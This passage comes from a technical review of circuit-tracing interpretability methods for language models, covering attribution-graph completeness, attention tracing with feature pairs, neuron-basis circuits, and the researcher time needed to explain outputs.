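These scores all describe the full graph, but people read a pruned one. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. The table shows how completeness fell as they pruned the acronym graph from 236 nodes to 27.

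| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowered completeness by only 0.04, while the later cut from 55 to 27 lowered it by 0.12.

The supernode diagrams in papers are smaller still and have no score. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to calculate one because the diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt. The Dallas diagram, for example, shows a path through Texas but not what share of the model's computation the diagram contains.

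### Unusual text

Average scores are a poor guide to how much of the computation a graph covers on any single prompt. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a harmful request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the model's reply, but almost all the nodes on the prompt's tokens were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what in the request had triggered the refusal.

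They did not find this surprising, because the prompt was very different from typical ones and a transcoder is likely to do badly on such text. But it is a serious weakness for explaining single outputs, since people often want an explanation because a prompt or a response was strange. Anyone who draws the graph can at least see the failure in the error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to flag prompts on which the method works poorly. Tracing the model's own neurons avoids these error nodes, but the units are less readable.

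### Omissions that do not lower the scores

Some gaps leave both scores unchanged, such as the omission of features that matter because they are inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for well-known people. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features are off. If the model invents a fact about someone obscure, an account of the error has to explain why those features were off in that case too. But an inactive feature has zero activation and therefore no outgoing influence. The graph leaves it out by default, and no error node takes its place.

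Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph and see what suppressed it, but they first have to suspect that it is relevant, and there are tens of millions of candidates. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and studying features that were active on at least one of them. They also suggest switching off active features one at a time and noting which inactive ones become active. Both methods require forward passes other than the one the graph describes.

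Features that are too narrow to be useful also count fully toward the scores. Examples are the many partial "say during" features, which became less general as the transcoder grew. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a broader one in some of the cases the broader one should cover. This can leave a feature for, say, all US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A larger transcoder therefore tends to cover more of the computation, with less error, but to divide it into narrower and less natural pieces than a smaller one does.

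Merging features into supernodes partly makes up for this, but it takes much manual work and probably loses information. Merging also makes mechanisms harder to compare across prompts, since different features in the same supernode may be active each time. Ameisen and colleagues expect that a full solution will need features at several levels of generality, and they suggest newer sparse autoencoders that learn nested sets of features as a possible start.

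The scores also don't depend on whether anyone has understood a feature correctly, so a feature with a wrong label still counts as covered. Ameisen and colleagues consider their own labels typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active and how strongly.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) show in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that higher scores need not bring a clearer explanation. They built graphs for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model using several kinds of sparse autoencoder. Across 300 conversations, features trained on the average activity over a whole conversational turn scored lower on both measures than features trained on single tokens. But when they traced one long conversation that had ended in repetitive nonsense, the turn-averaged features led back to a feature for jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around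 a model's safety training), while the single-token features led to ones for chemical names and "JSON". This is only an illustration, because it covers one conversation and they assembled the graph by hand. They also found that both scores rose as conversations got longer, for reasons they have not established.

### Missing attention

Leaving out attention ruins more graphs than any other omission. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still not explain why any head attended to the position it did. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this made their graphs "essentially useless".

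In their simplest example, a text mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier mention to the output, so it explains only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. It leaves out the more interesting step, which is how the model picked out that word. In this respect, the method is a step backwards from earlier research on small attention-only models, which had already explained this kind of copying through induction heads. These heads read from a token because the token before it matches the current one, and here both are "Aunt".

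The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers B. The graph traces this answer to features on the token "B" and the tokens after it, so it omits the step where the model identifies 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated manually and found three features that seem to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the researchers could only guess how the features steered attention.

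### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a repair. Before a head produces its attention pattern, it calculates a score for each position it could read from. The score depends on two residual stream vectors, x_q at the current position (the query side) and x_k at the position it might read from (the key side):

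score = x_qᵀ W x_k

The matrix W combines the head's query and key weights. Sparse autoencoders can write each residual stream vector as a sum of active features, plus a constant term and an error. If feature i has activation a_i on the query side, feature j has activation b_j on the key side, and d_i and d_j are the vectors they write, the score becomes:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W d_j) + terms involving the constants and errors

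Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can rank the pairs by the size of their terms and see which ones raised or lowered the score. The lists can be very long. With 100 active features on each side, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions.

It is also necessary to know which heads carried each edge. That is hard to calculate in a transcoder graph, because an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. No edge can then involve a chain of heads. The contribution of head h to the edge from source feature s to target feature t is:

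contribution_h = a_s a_t (d_tᵀ O_h V_h d_s) · α_h

The matrices O_h and V_h describe how the head transforms what it copies, and α_h is its attention weight between the two positions.

This design gives up one of the transcoder's main advantages, which is that effects through the MLP are linear. An MLP's nonlinear function again lies between one layer's features and the next, so these effects may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. Kamath and colleagues had tried two alternatives, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

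### What the repaired graphs found

In the "Aunt Sally" text, the heads that copied "Sally" favoured both names in general and names of aunts and uncles specifically. An earlier set of heads had moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" by matching first-name features with features for titles that precede names. Kamath and colleagues tested the account of the copying heads by reducing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only where those heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped copying and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to make the change in roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. This suggests that later heads normally compensate when some stop working.

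For the multiple-choice question, the new graph confirmed much of the earlier guess. The heads tend to read from correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers could redirect the model's choice by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. The new graph explained one more step of the computation, but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes, the older problem, hid the inputs from other tokens.

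Another case revealed a mechanism that the original method would probably have missed. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when Kamath and colleagues asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when they asked whether it is red. They expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence that it did. Much the same features on "banana" fed into both judgements, but different attention heads carried the information. One set of heads became active when the colour and the object matched and the other when they clashed, and the pairs of colour and banana features explained why. Changing the colour features that these heads received was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

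### How much of the gap remains

The list of feature pairs explains a head's score for one position, but the attention pattern depends on how that score compares with the scores for the other positions. A head may read from "Sally" partly because every other word scored low. The method calculates those other scores too, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

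In *HeadVis* (May 2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic used a tool for studying individual attention heads to re-examine the head that selects multiple-choice answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, though the researchers are not fully convinced that this is a single behaviour. The earlier explanation was correct for the prompt it covered but too narrow as a general description of the head.

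A second head in the same study shows how an interpretation based on individual examples can fail on new inputs. The model splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head reads from the second to the first. The feature pairs suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head did so strongly only for years up to 1986. The feature pairs did not indicate that limit, so an account based on them would have been wrong about 1990.

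Luger and colleagues conclude that attention still has no equivalent of the transcoder, which would split an attention layer into readable parts that faithfully reproduce it. This is difficult because one head may do several unrelated jobs, and they suspect that some jobs are spread over several heads. Another difficulty is that a head compares positions along many directions at once, while a transcoder feature reads from one direction.

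Other groups are working on the same problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies small, readable parts of the space in which an attention head compares queries with keys, and calculates how much each part adds to the attention score. Its experiments include open models with four and eight billion parameters. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces whole attention layers with sparse components. OpenMOSS, which develops open interpretability tools, combined these components with transcoders so that attention gets its own nodes in the graph. Users can draw such graphs on Neuronpedia for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and each attention node lists the feature pairs that contributed most to where it read from (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, *Interp Explorer,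 Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026).

Luger and colleagues have reservations about this design. Each component can write in only one direction, so a behaviour that needs several directions, such as copying any word that comes up, gets split across many components. This would extend the feature-splitting problem to attention. The rule that determines where each component reads from is also as hard to interpret as before.

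Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention patterns sparse. Explaining 90% of an average edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. In one example, five heads were enough, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. But the extra training produces a different model, so these graphs would explain a production model's outputs only if the developer released the sparse version.

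## Tracing the model's own neurons instead of learned features

Error nodes exist because a transcoder only approximates the MLP layers. A graph whose nodes are the model's own MLP neurons avoids this approximation and requires no second network to be trained. Researchers mostly didn't use neurons this way because single neurons in language models had seemed unreadable. In 2026, three research groups published evidence that neurons are more readable than most of the field had assumed, though critics disputed some of that evidence.

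### How neuron tracing works

Most current models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers together. If x is the rescaled residual stream vector that enters the MLP layer, the activation of neuron i is:

a_i = SiLU(g_i · x) × (u_i · x)

The neuron then adds a_i d_i to the residual stream. The vectors g_i, u_i and d_i are part of the model's weights. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. The first factor therefore works as a gate, while the second usually sets the sign of a_i. Whatever activates the neuron, it can only add a positive or negative multiple of d_i. Researchers often treat these two signs, or poles, as separate units.

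At the research organisation Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, scored each neuron by its contribution to a chosen quantity m, such as how strongly the model prefers one verb to another:

score_i = a_i × ∂m/∂a_i

The second factor is the rate at which m changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation gives the neuron's whole contribution only if m depends linearly on the activation. The paper's method, RelP, makes this relationship nearly linear by fixing the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the sigmoid factor in each SiLU at their values on the prompt. This changes the gradients but not the forward pass.

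One nonlinearity remains because a gated neuron still multiplies two terms that both depend on x. If the terms are 3 and 2 and the fixed number is 1, the activation is 6. A plain gradient calculation would assign a credit of 3 × 2 = 6 to the first term and 2 × 3 = 6 to the second, or 12 in total. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 6.

The same calculation gives the edges between neurons. Integrated gradients, a more common method, moves each activation in small steps from a baseline to its actual value and averages the gradients over those steps. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for integrated gradients and one for RelP.

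### How small the circuits are

They compared neurons with features on a grammar benchmark, in which the model has to continue a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones and set all the others to their average activation. They then ran the original model with these changes on 40 new pairs and calculated:

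faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m_none is the model's preference for the right verb when every neuron is at its average. If the full model preferred that verb by 5 points, the fully averaged model by 1 and the circuit by 4.6, faithfulness would be 0.9. The researchers also ran the opposite test, in which they averaged out only the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared. (They call this completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph.)

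Circuits of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, in a model with roughly 459,000 neurons at each token position. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features to do equally well, but with RelP they did not. The comparison was not biased against the autoencoders, because their error terms could be included in the circuit as nodes. Neurons also did nearly as well as the features on two Gemma 2 models.

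Some earlier studies reached a worse verdict on neurons because they used the term for the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector. Circuits built from these coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the activations inside the layer. This is probably because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which favors aligning useful quantities with single activations during training. No such function acts on the output coordinates.

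However, these circuits explain only a narrow contrast. A circuit that separates "have" from "has" might not explain why the model produced either form rather than "were". The attention heads also ran normally throughout the test.

To test neurons on a longer chain of reasoning, Arora and colleagues returned to the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Tracing gave 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is striking because the model and the kind of unit are different. But some of the labels are loose: one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un". The researchers had also excluded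 12 neurons by hand from all their circuits.

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way expected from their labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer. The five successes are evidence from interventions on the original model. However, the researchers could choose a suitable factor for each group, and the test doesn't show what the other 234 neurons contributed.

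In another experiment, the researchers changed a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 while the model answered 50 questions about state capitals. In most cases, this switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is better evidence than one successful example because the neuron had the same role across many prompts.

### Why an earlier comparison favoured transcoders

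Ameisen and colleagues had tested neurons in 2025 and reached the opposite conclusion, finding that both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. But they had set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero, and for their graphs they chose a threshold that left the remaining activity about as interpretable as the features of their smallest transcoders. Discarding the weaker activations introduces a reconstruction error that the full set of neurons doesn't have. Arora and colleagues object that the tests left out the simplest comparison, which is to replace the transcoder with neurons and keep the rest of the method the same.

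The two results are compatible. A transcoder may be the better sparse approximation of everything an MLP layer does, even if explaining one choice between two words takes no more neurons than features. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders rather than cross-layer transcoders, so they have not shown that neuron graphs are as good as the best feature graphs.

The interpretability scores in the 2025 comparison came from language models that judged how well each unit could be described. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that, in many settings, common quality metrics and automatic explanations failed to distinguish autoencoders trained on real models from ones trained on models with random weights. A unit, whether a neuron or a feature, can therefore score well without reflecting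 anything the model learned.

### Which inputs activate a neuron

The older case against neurons is based on the inputs that activate them. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Later results looked worse. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer model for readability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. *NeuronScope* (2026) argued that a single description of a neuron tends to be vague because many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns.

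Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argued that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated patterns started with one pattern and extended to related ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated patterns.

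In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor considers. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines.

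Cammarata and four colleagues tested the idea more systematically in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on every forward pass raised the model's loss (its prediction error on text) by only 2.9%.

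They traced what activates each neuron and which later components use its output, then grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons remained mixed.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

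- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- A model wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

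The first test is lenient, because random text is seldom about a neuron's subject. The second is more relevant to explaining outputs, because it measures whether the description captures the part of the activity that the model uses. But it checks only the description of one neuron, not an account of how the many neurons involved produced an answer.

### How many neurons matter at once

The 92.2% figure makes the model look simpler than it is. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, rather than 7.8%.

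The group then measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token still rose.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
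| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron grammar circuit. The table shows how many neurons a model needs to predict ordinary text nearly as well as before, while the circuit contains only those that determine one choice between two verbs. An account of a single output can be short only if it answers a similarly specific question.

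Expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective on the tokens the router sends them, but part of this selectivity may also come from the router. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

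The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the question of which prompts the neuron results apply to. Interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour in new situations, where neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may be harder to describe. It is also unknown whether the results hold for laboratories' models with unpublished architectures.

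### What a neuron writes

Much of the disagreement about single neurons comes from treating what activates a neuron as its meaning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. They describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention that name.

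Neurons look much less mixed when measured this way. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that responds to many unrelated inputs can still make one clear contribution each time, so this figure isn't the share of neurons with several meanings. Explaining a single output only requires knowing what the neuron contributed to that output.

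The finding depends on how well researchers can interpret the vectors that neurons write. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages over many token positions to estimate what a vector in a middle layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of these positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, and have built an improved version of the lens. Noisy readings could cause researchers to miss a second concept or see one that isn't there.

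Some evidence doesn't rest on the lens alone. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also steered models with neuron outputs about as well as with trained methods. For detecting harmful text, neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

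Facts are a harder case because researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. So if switching off one well-labelled neuron has no effect, the label may still be right, and other neurons may be serving the same function. Similar redundancy might explain why the "state" group failed in the Dallas test, but Arora and colleagues did not establish the cause.

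Researchers have also proposed units of analysis other than single neurons and features from a separately trained dictionary. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) looks for features directly in MLP activations, partly because sparse autoencoder features often do badly in causal tests. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) argues that a basic unit should describe the model's activity accurately and keep a clear meaning across texts, and that neither neurons nor the usual learned features fully do both.

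### What changes for one output

If neurons are good enough units, the largest gain is that nobody has to train transcoders before tracing a model. A developer could trace a new model as soon as training finished, and outsiders could trace any model whose weights they can download, including the many that have no transcoders. They could also compare versions of a model from different stages of training without fitting new features to each.

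Paths in a neuron graph would no longer end at error nodes. The full graph would get perfect completeness and replacement scores by construction, so researchers could not use these scores to judge whether the explanation was good. They would have to judge the graph by how much it lost in pruning and by experiments on the model. Those experiments would at least act on parts that the model really has. The edges would still describe a linear approximation on one prompt, so they would need testing just as the edges in feature graphs do.

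Tracing neurons might make some problems worse. A neuron writes at only one layer, so the long chains of repeated concepts that cross-layer transcoders merge would reappear. Ameisen and colleagues warn that missing a single link in such a chain stops a researcher from tracing the path further back. If outputs keep their meaning across layers, software could merge some of the repeats. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group and describe them.

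A neuron graph would still not explain attention, because RelP holds the attention patterns fixed, as the transcoder method does. In principle, researchers could split an attention score into contributions from pairs of neuron outputs, as Kamath and colleagues did with pairs of features. But each position has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so there could be billions of pairs, and researchers would also need to split the attention heads' outputs. A neuron graph of the multiple-choice question about the Second World War would therefore still not show how the model picked out 1945.

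## Researcher time and how often tracing succeeds

A person still has to turn a graph into an account of the output, whether its nodes are features or neurons. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw data in their graphs of little use on its own, and they consider the interface they built for exploring it one of their most important contributions. The number of outputs a developer could explain depends largely on the hours a researcher spends in that interface.

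### The work after the software finishes

The researcher first labels the features by reading example passages for each one. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable. The researcher also has to decide which part of a feature's meaning matters for the prompt. One Texas feature in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas, but the legal part is irrelevant to the answer "Austin".

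A researcher who reads only a short passage can miss what activates a unit. *ADAG* tested this on neurons in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the cause was often further back.

Next, the researcher merges nodes into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by their outputs and by their edges in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings the researchers needed.

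The researcher then follows the strongest edges between groups, often backwards from the output. This takes judgement, because almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied had several parallel paths.

Finally, the researcher plans the interventions, choosing for each one a group of features, how strongly to suppress it, and the last layer at which to apply the change. Setting the features to zero is often too weak to change the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues often multiplied the features' original values by negative numbers. In one acronym prompt, reversing the sign of a single-feature group had only a minor effect on the output, while multiplying its value by −5 had a visible one. They chose these strengths largely by trial and error, which adds to the time.

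### How long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can identify the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. These figures apply only to prompts on which the method works, and they exclude some of the follow-up validation and the time needed to learn the interface. Anthropic's announcement gives a less precise figure of a few hours, with no breakdown, so the difference may not mean much.

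Later papers give similar numbers, but mostly repeat earlier ones. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite about two hours per prompt for an experienced tracer. Patel and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues for an estimate of one to two hours to annotate a graph fully. These figures are impressions from practice, not results of timed trials. In the joint review of circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues list an open problem of how to measure the time from noticing a new behaviour to finding and validating a correct explanation.

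Two hours is only enough to read a small part of a graph. The denser graphs that Patel and colleagues processed had about 585 features each, which would leave 12 seconds per feature. In the 15 human-annotated graphs they used for comparison, people had grouped an average of only 34 features, and two hours would allow three and a half minutes for each of those. The overall picture therefore comes from a few dozen features that a person selected.

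### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the rate is hard to quantify. They also say that the cases they published are successes and a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. Those cases alone would therefore give a misleading idea of how often tracing works.

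The researchers themselves judged what counted as "satisfying insight", so the measure is closer to plausibility than to any of the higher standards of verification. Some promising accounts presumably fail when researchers test them, so probably fewer than a quarter of prompts would yield a verified account.

The rate also depends on the prompts and the tools. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method partly on short prompts designed to exercise basic abilities, such as recalling a fact or completing an analogy, and users' prompts are usually longer and less tidy. But the estimate dates from March 2025, before researchers could trace why attention heads read from particular positions. Once they could, they were able to explain some prompts on which the original graphs had failed, including the "Aunt Sally" text. Error nodes remain an obstacle on open models too, where Lindsey and colleagues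 report that in many cases there are too many to trace the important circuits.

### What 1,000 outputs would take

Suppose a developer wanted to explain 1,000 outputs, at two hours each and with a success rate of one in four:

1,000 × 2 hours = 2,000 hours of work

1,000 × 1/4 = 250 outputs explained

2,000 / 250 = 8 hours per explained output

At 40 hours a week, this would take one person 50 weeks. The calculation assumes that:

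- the researcher traces one token per output
- a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one
- the one-in-four rate holds for ordinary outputs
- prompts are short
- nobody tests the resulting accounts

The second assumption is probably too pessimistic. If a researcher could recognise a hopeless graph after ten minutes, the 750 failures would take 125 hours and the 250 successes would take 500 hours. The total would fall to 625 hours, or 2.5 hours per explained output. Testing the 250 accounts would add to this, and at two hours each the total would be 1,125 hours.

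The first assumption matters much more. Tracing every token of a single 100-token reply would take 200 hours. A researcher would normally trace only the few tokens that determined the model's answer, but finding those tokens also takes work, and longer prompts make each graph harder to read. At these rates, a team could investigate a limited number of concerning outputs but could not routinely explain a large sample of a production model's outputs.

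### The cost of training transcoders

The hours above also exclude training the transcoders. By the earlier estimate, training a cross-layer transcoder for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take 3,844 hours on one H100 processor. If it were used to trace 1,000 outputs, training would add less than four processor-hours per output, so the researcher's time is likely to be the main constraint for a model of this size.

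Training a transcoder for a production model could take far more compute. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has six times as many features as the one in the Gemma estimate, and Ameisen and colleagues trained it on about 5.3 times as many tokens. If Haiku had the same width and number of layers as that Gemma model, its transcoder would have taken roughly 120,000 H100 hours to train (6 × 5.3 × 3,844). This is only a rough guide, since Haiku's real dimensions could be quite different. A developer that traced thousands of outputs could spread this compute across them, but would have to train another transcoder for each new model it wanted to trace with features.

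Data storage is a separate problem for smaller groups. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the activations for one billion tokens, from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, take up more than 130 terabytes. Groups store this much partly so they can shuffle the tokens before training. Ameisen and colleagues found that skipping the shuffle made their transcoders significantly worse, but the joint review found that it made training less stable and had little effect on the final result. If the second finding holds generally, groups could compute activations during training and store far less.

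### Where labels went wrong

Careful readers often mislabel features when they rely on example passages alone. Ameisen and colleagues checked such labels for addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found numerous mistakes.

One was the 6 + 9 feature, which they had taken for a feature for sums ending in 5. The examples misled them because the answer to a 6 + 9 sum always ends in 5, so every passage fits both labels. A sum such as 7 + 8 would distinguish the two labels, because a feature for sums ending in 5 would be active there and a feature for 6 + 9 would not. The mistake would also change the account by presenting an intermediate step, in which the model looks up a pair of digits, as the result of the calculation.

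The researchers also had trouble distinguishing features that track the rough size of a number at different scales. In other cases, they could not tell whether a feature responded only to a few particular numbers or just seemed to because those numbers were common in the example texts.

Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse in less structured areas, such as refusals, where dozens of features differ slightly. A wrong label there could easily go unnoticed. Imperfect labels are still useful, and the researchers found significant structure in their graphs despite them. But an account that depends on a fine distinction between two features needs more evidence than example passages.

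### Language models that group and label nodes

The simplest way to save time is to have a language model do the reading. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The model then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the rest in batches, and finally merged duplicates and dropped irrelevant groups. This cost about $0.05 per heavily pruned graph and $0.60 per dense one.

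They compared the results with the 15 human-annotated graphs using two tests. In the first, a language model saw a group's description and had to pick the one feature in ten that belonged to the group. In the second, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the group's features. The table gives results for the pipeline limited to the top 50 features, which produced groups about the same size as the human ones.

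| Groups made by | Correct feature picked | Correct passages picked |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours the pipeline because it uses the same kind of written descriptions that GPT-5 mini had sorted, while people could also group features by their connections in the graph. The second test is fairer, and the pipeline and people did equally well on it. Both tests measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it played the role its label suggests in the answer.

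The 97 successes on 100 two-step questions about capitals, described earlier, are closer to a test of the explanation, because Patel and colleagues also intervened on those groups. Suppressing the group for the intermediate state or country lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group's activity raised it. But when they tried the pipeline on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure found in earlier research. The pipeline also ignores each feature's layer, position in the prompt and edges, so a person still has to trace the paths.

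They also tried searching for interesting mechanisms without a question in mind. The pipeline annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, a second language model rated the graphs, and the researchers read the ten highest-rated. Two seemed interesting. In one, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was given a sentence about a highway that follows "the North" and continued it with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model's full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". This may be a case of planning ahead. Since nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, the two finds don't show how often such a search succeeds.

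*ADAG* groups neurons by their role in the computation. For each neuron, it calculates a profile of how much each prompt token contributed to the activation and how much the activation contributed to each likely output token. It puts neurons with similar profiles in the same group. One language model then proposes several descriptions, another predicts the profile from each description, and the pipeline keeps the description that led to the most accurate predictions.

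On questions about state capitals, the researchers scored human and automatic labels for eight groups by the correlation between predicted and actual profiles. Human and automatic labels did equally well on average at describing what activates a group (0.78 and 0.77). The automatic labels were better at describing what a group does to the output (0.81 against 0.65), but the pipeline had an advantage here because it selected its descriptions by this same score. It still did clearly worse than people at describing what activates the "say Austin" group (0.44 against 0.67).

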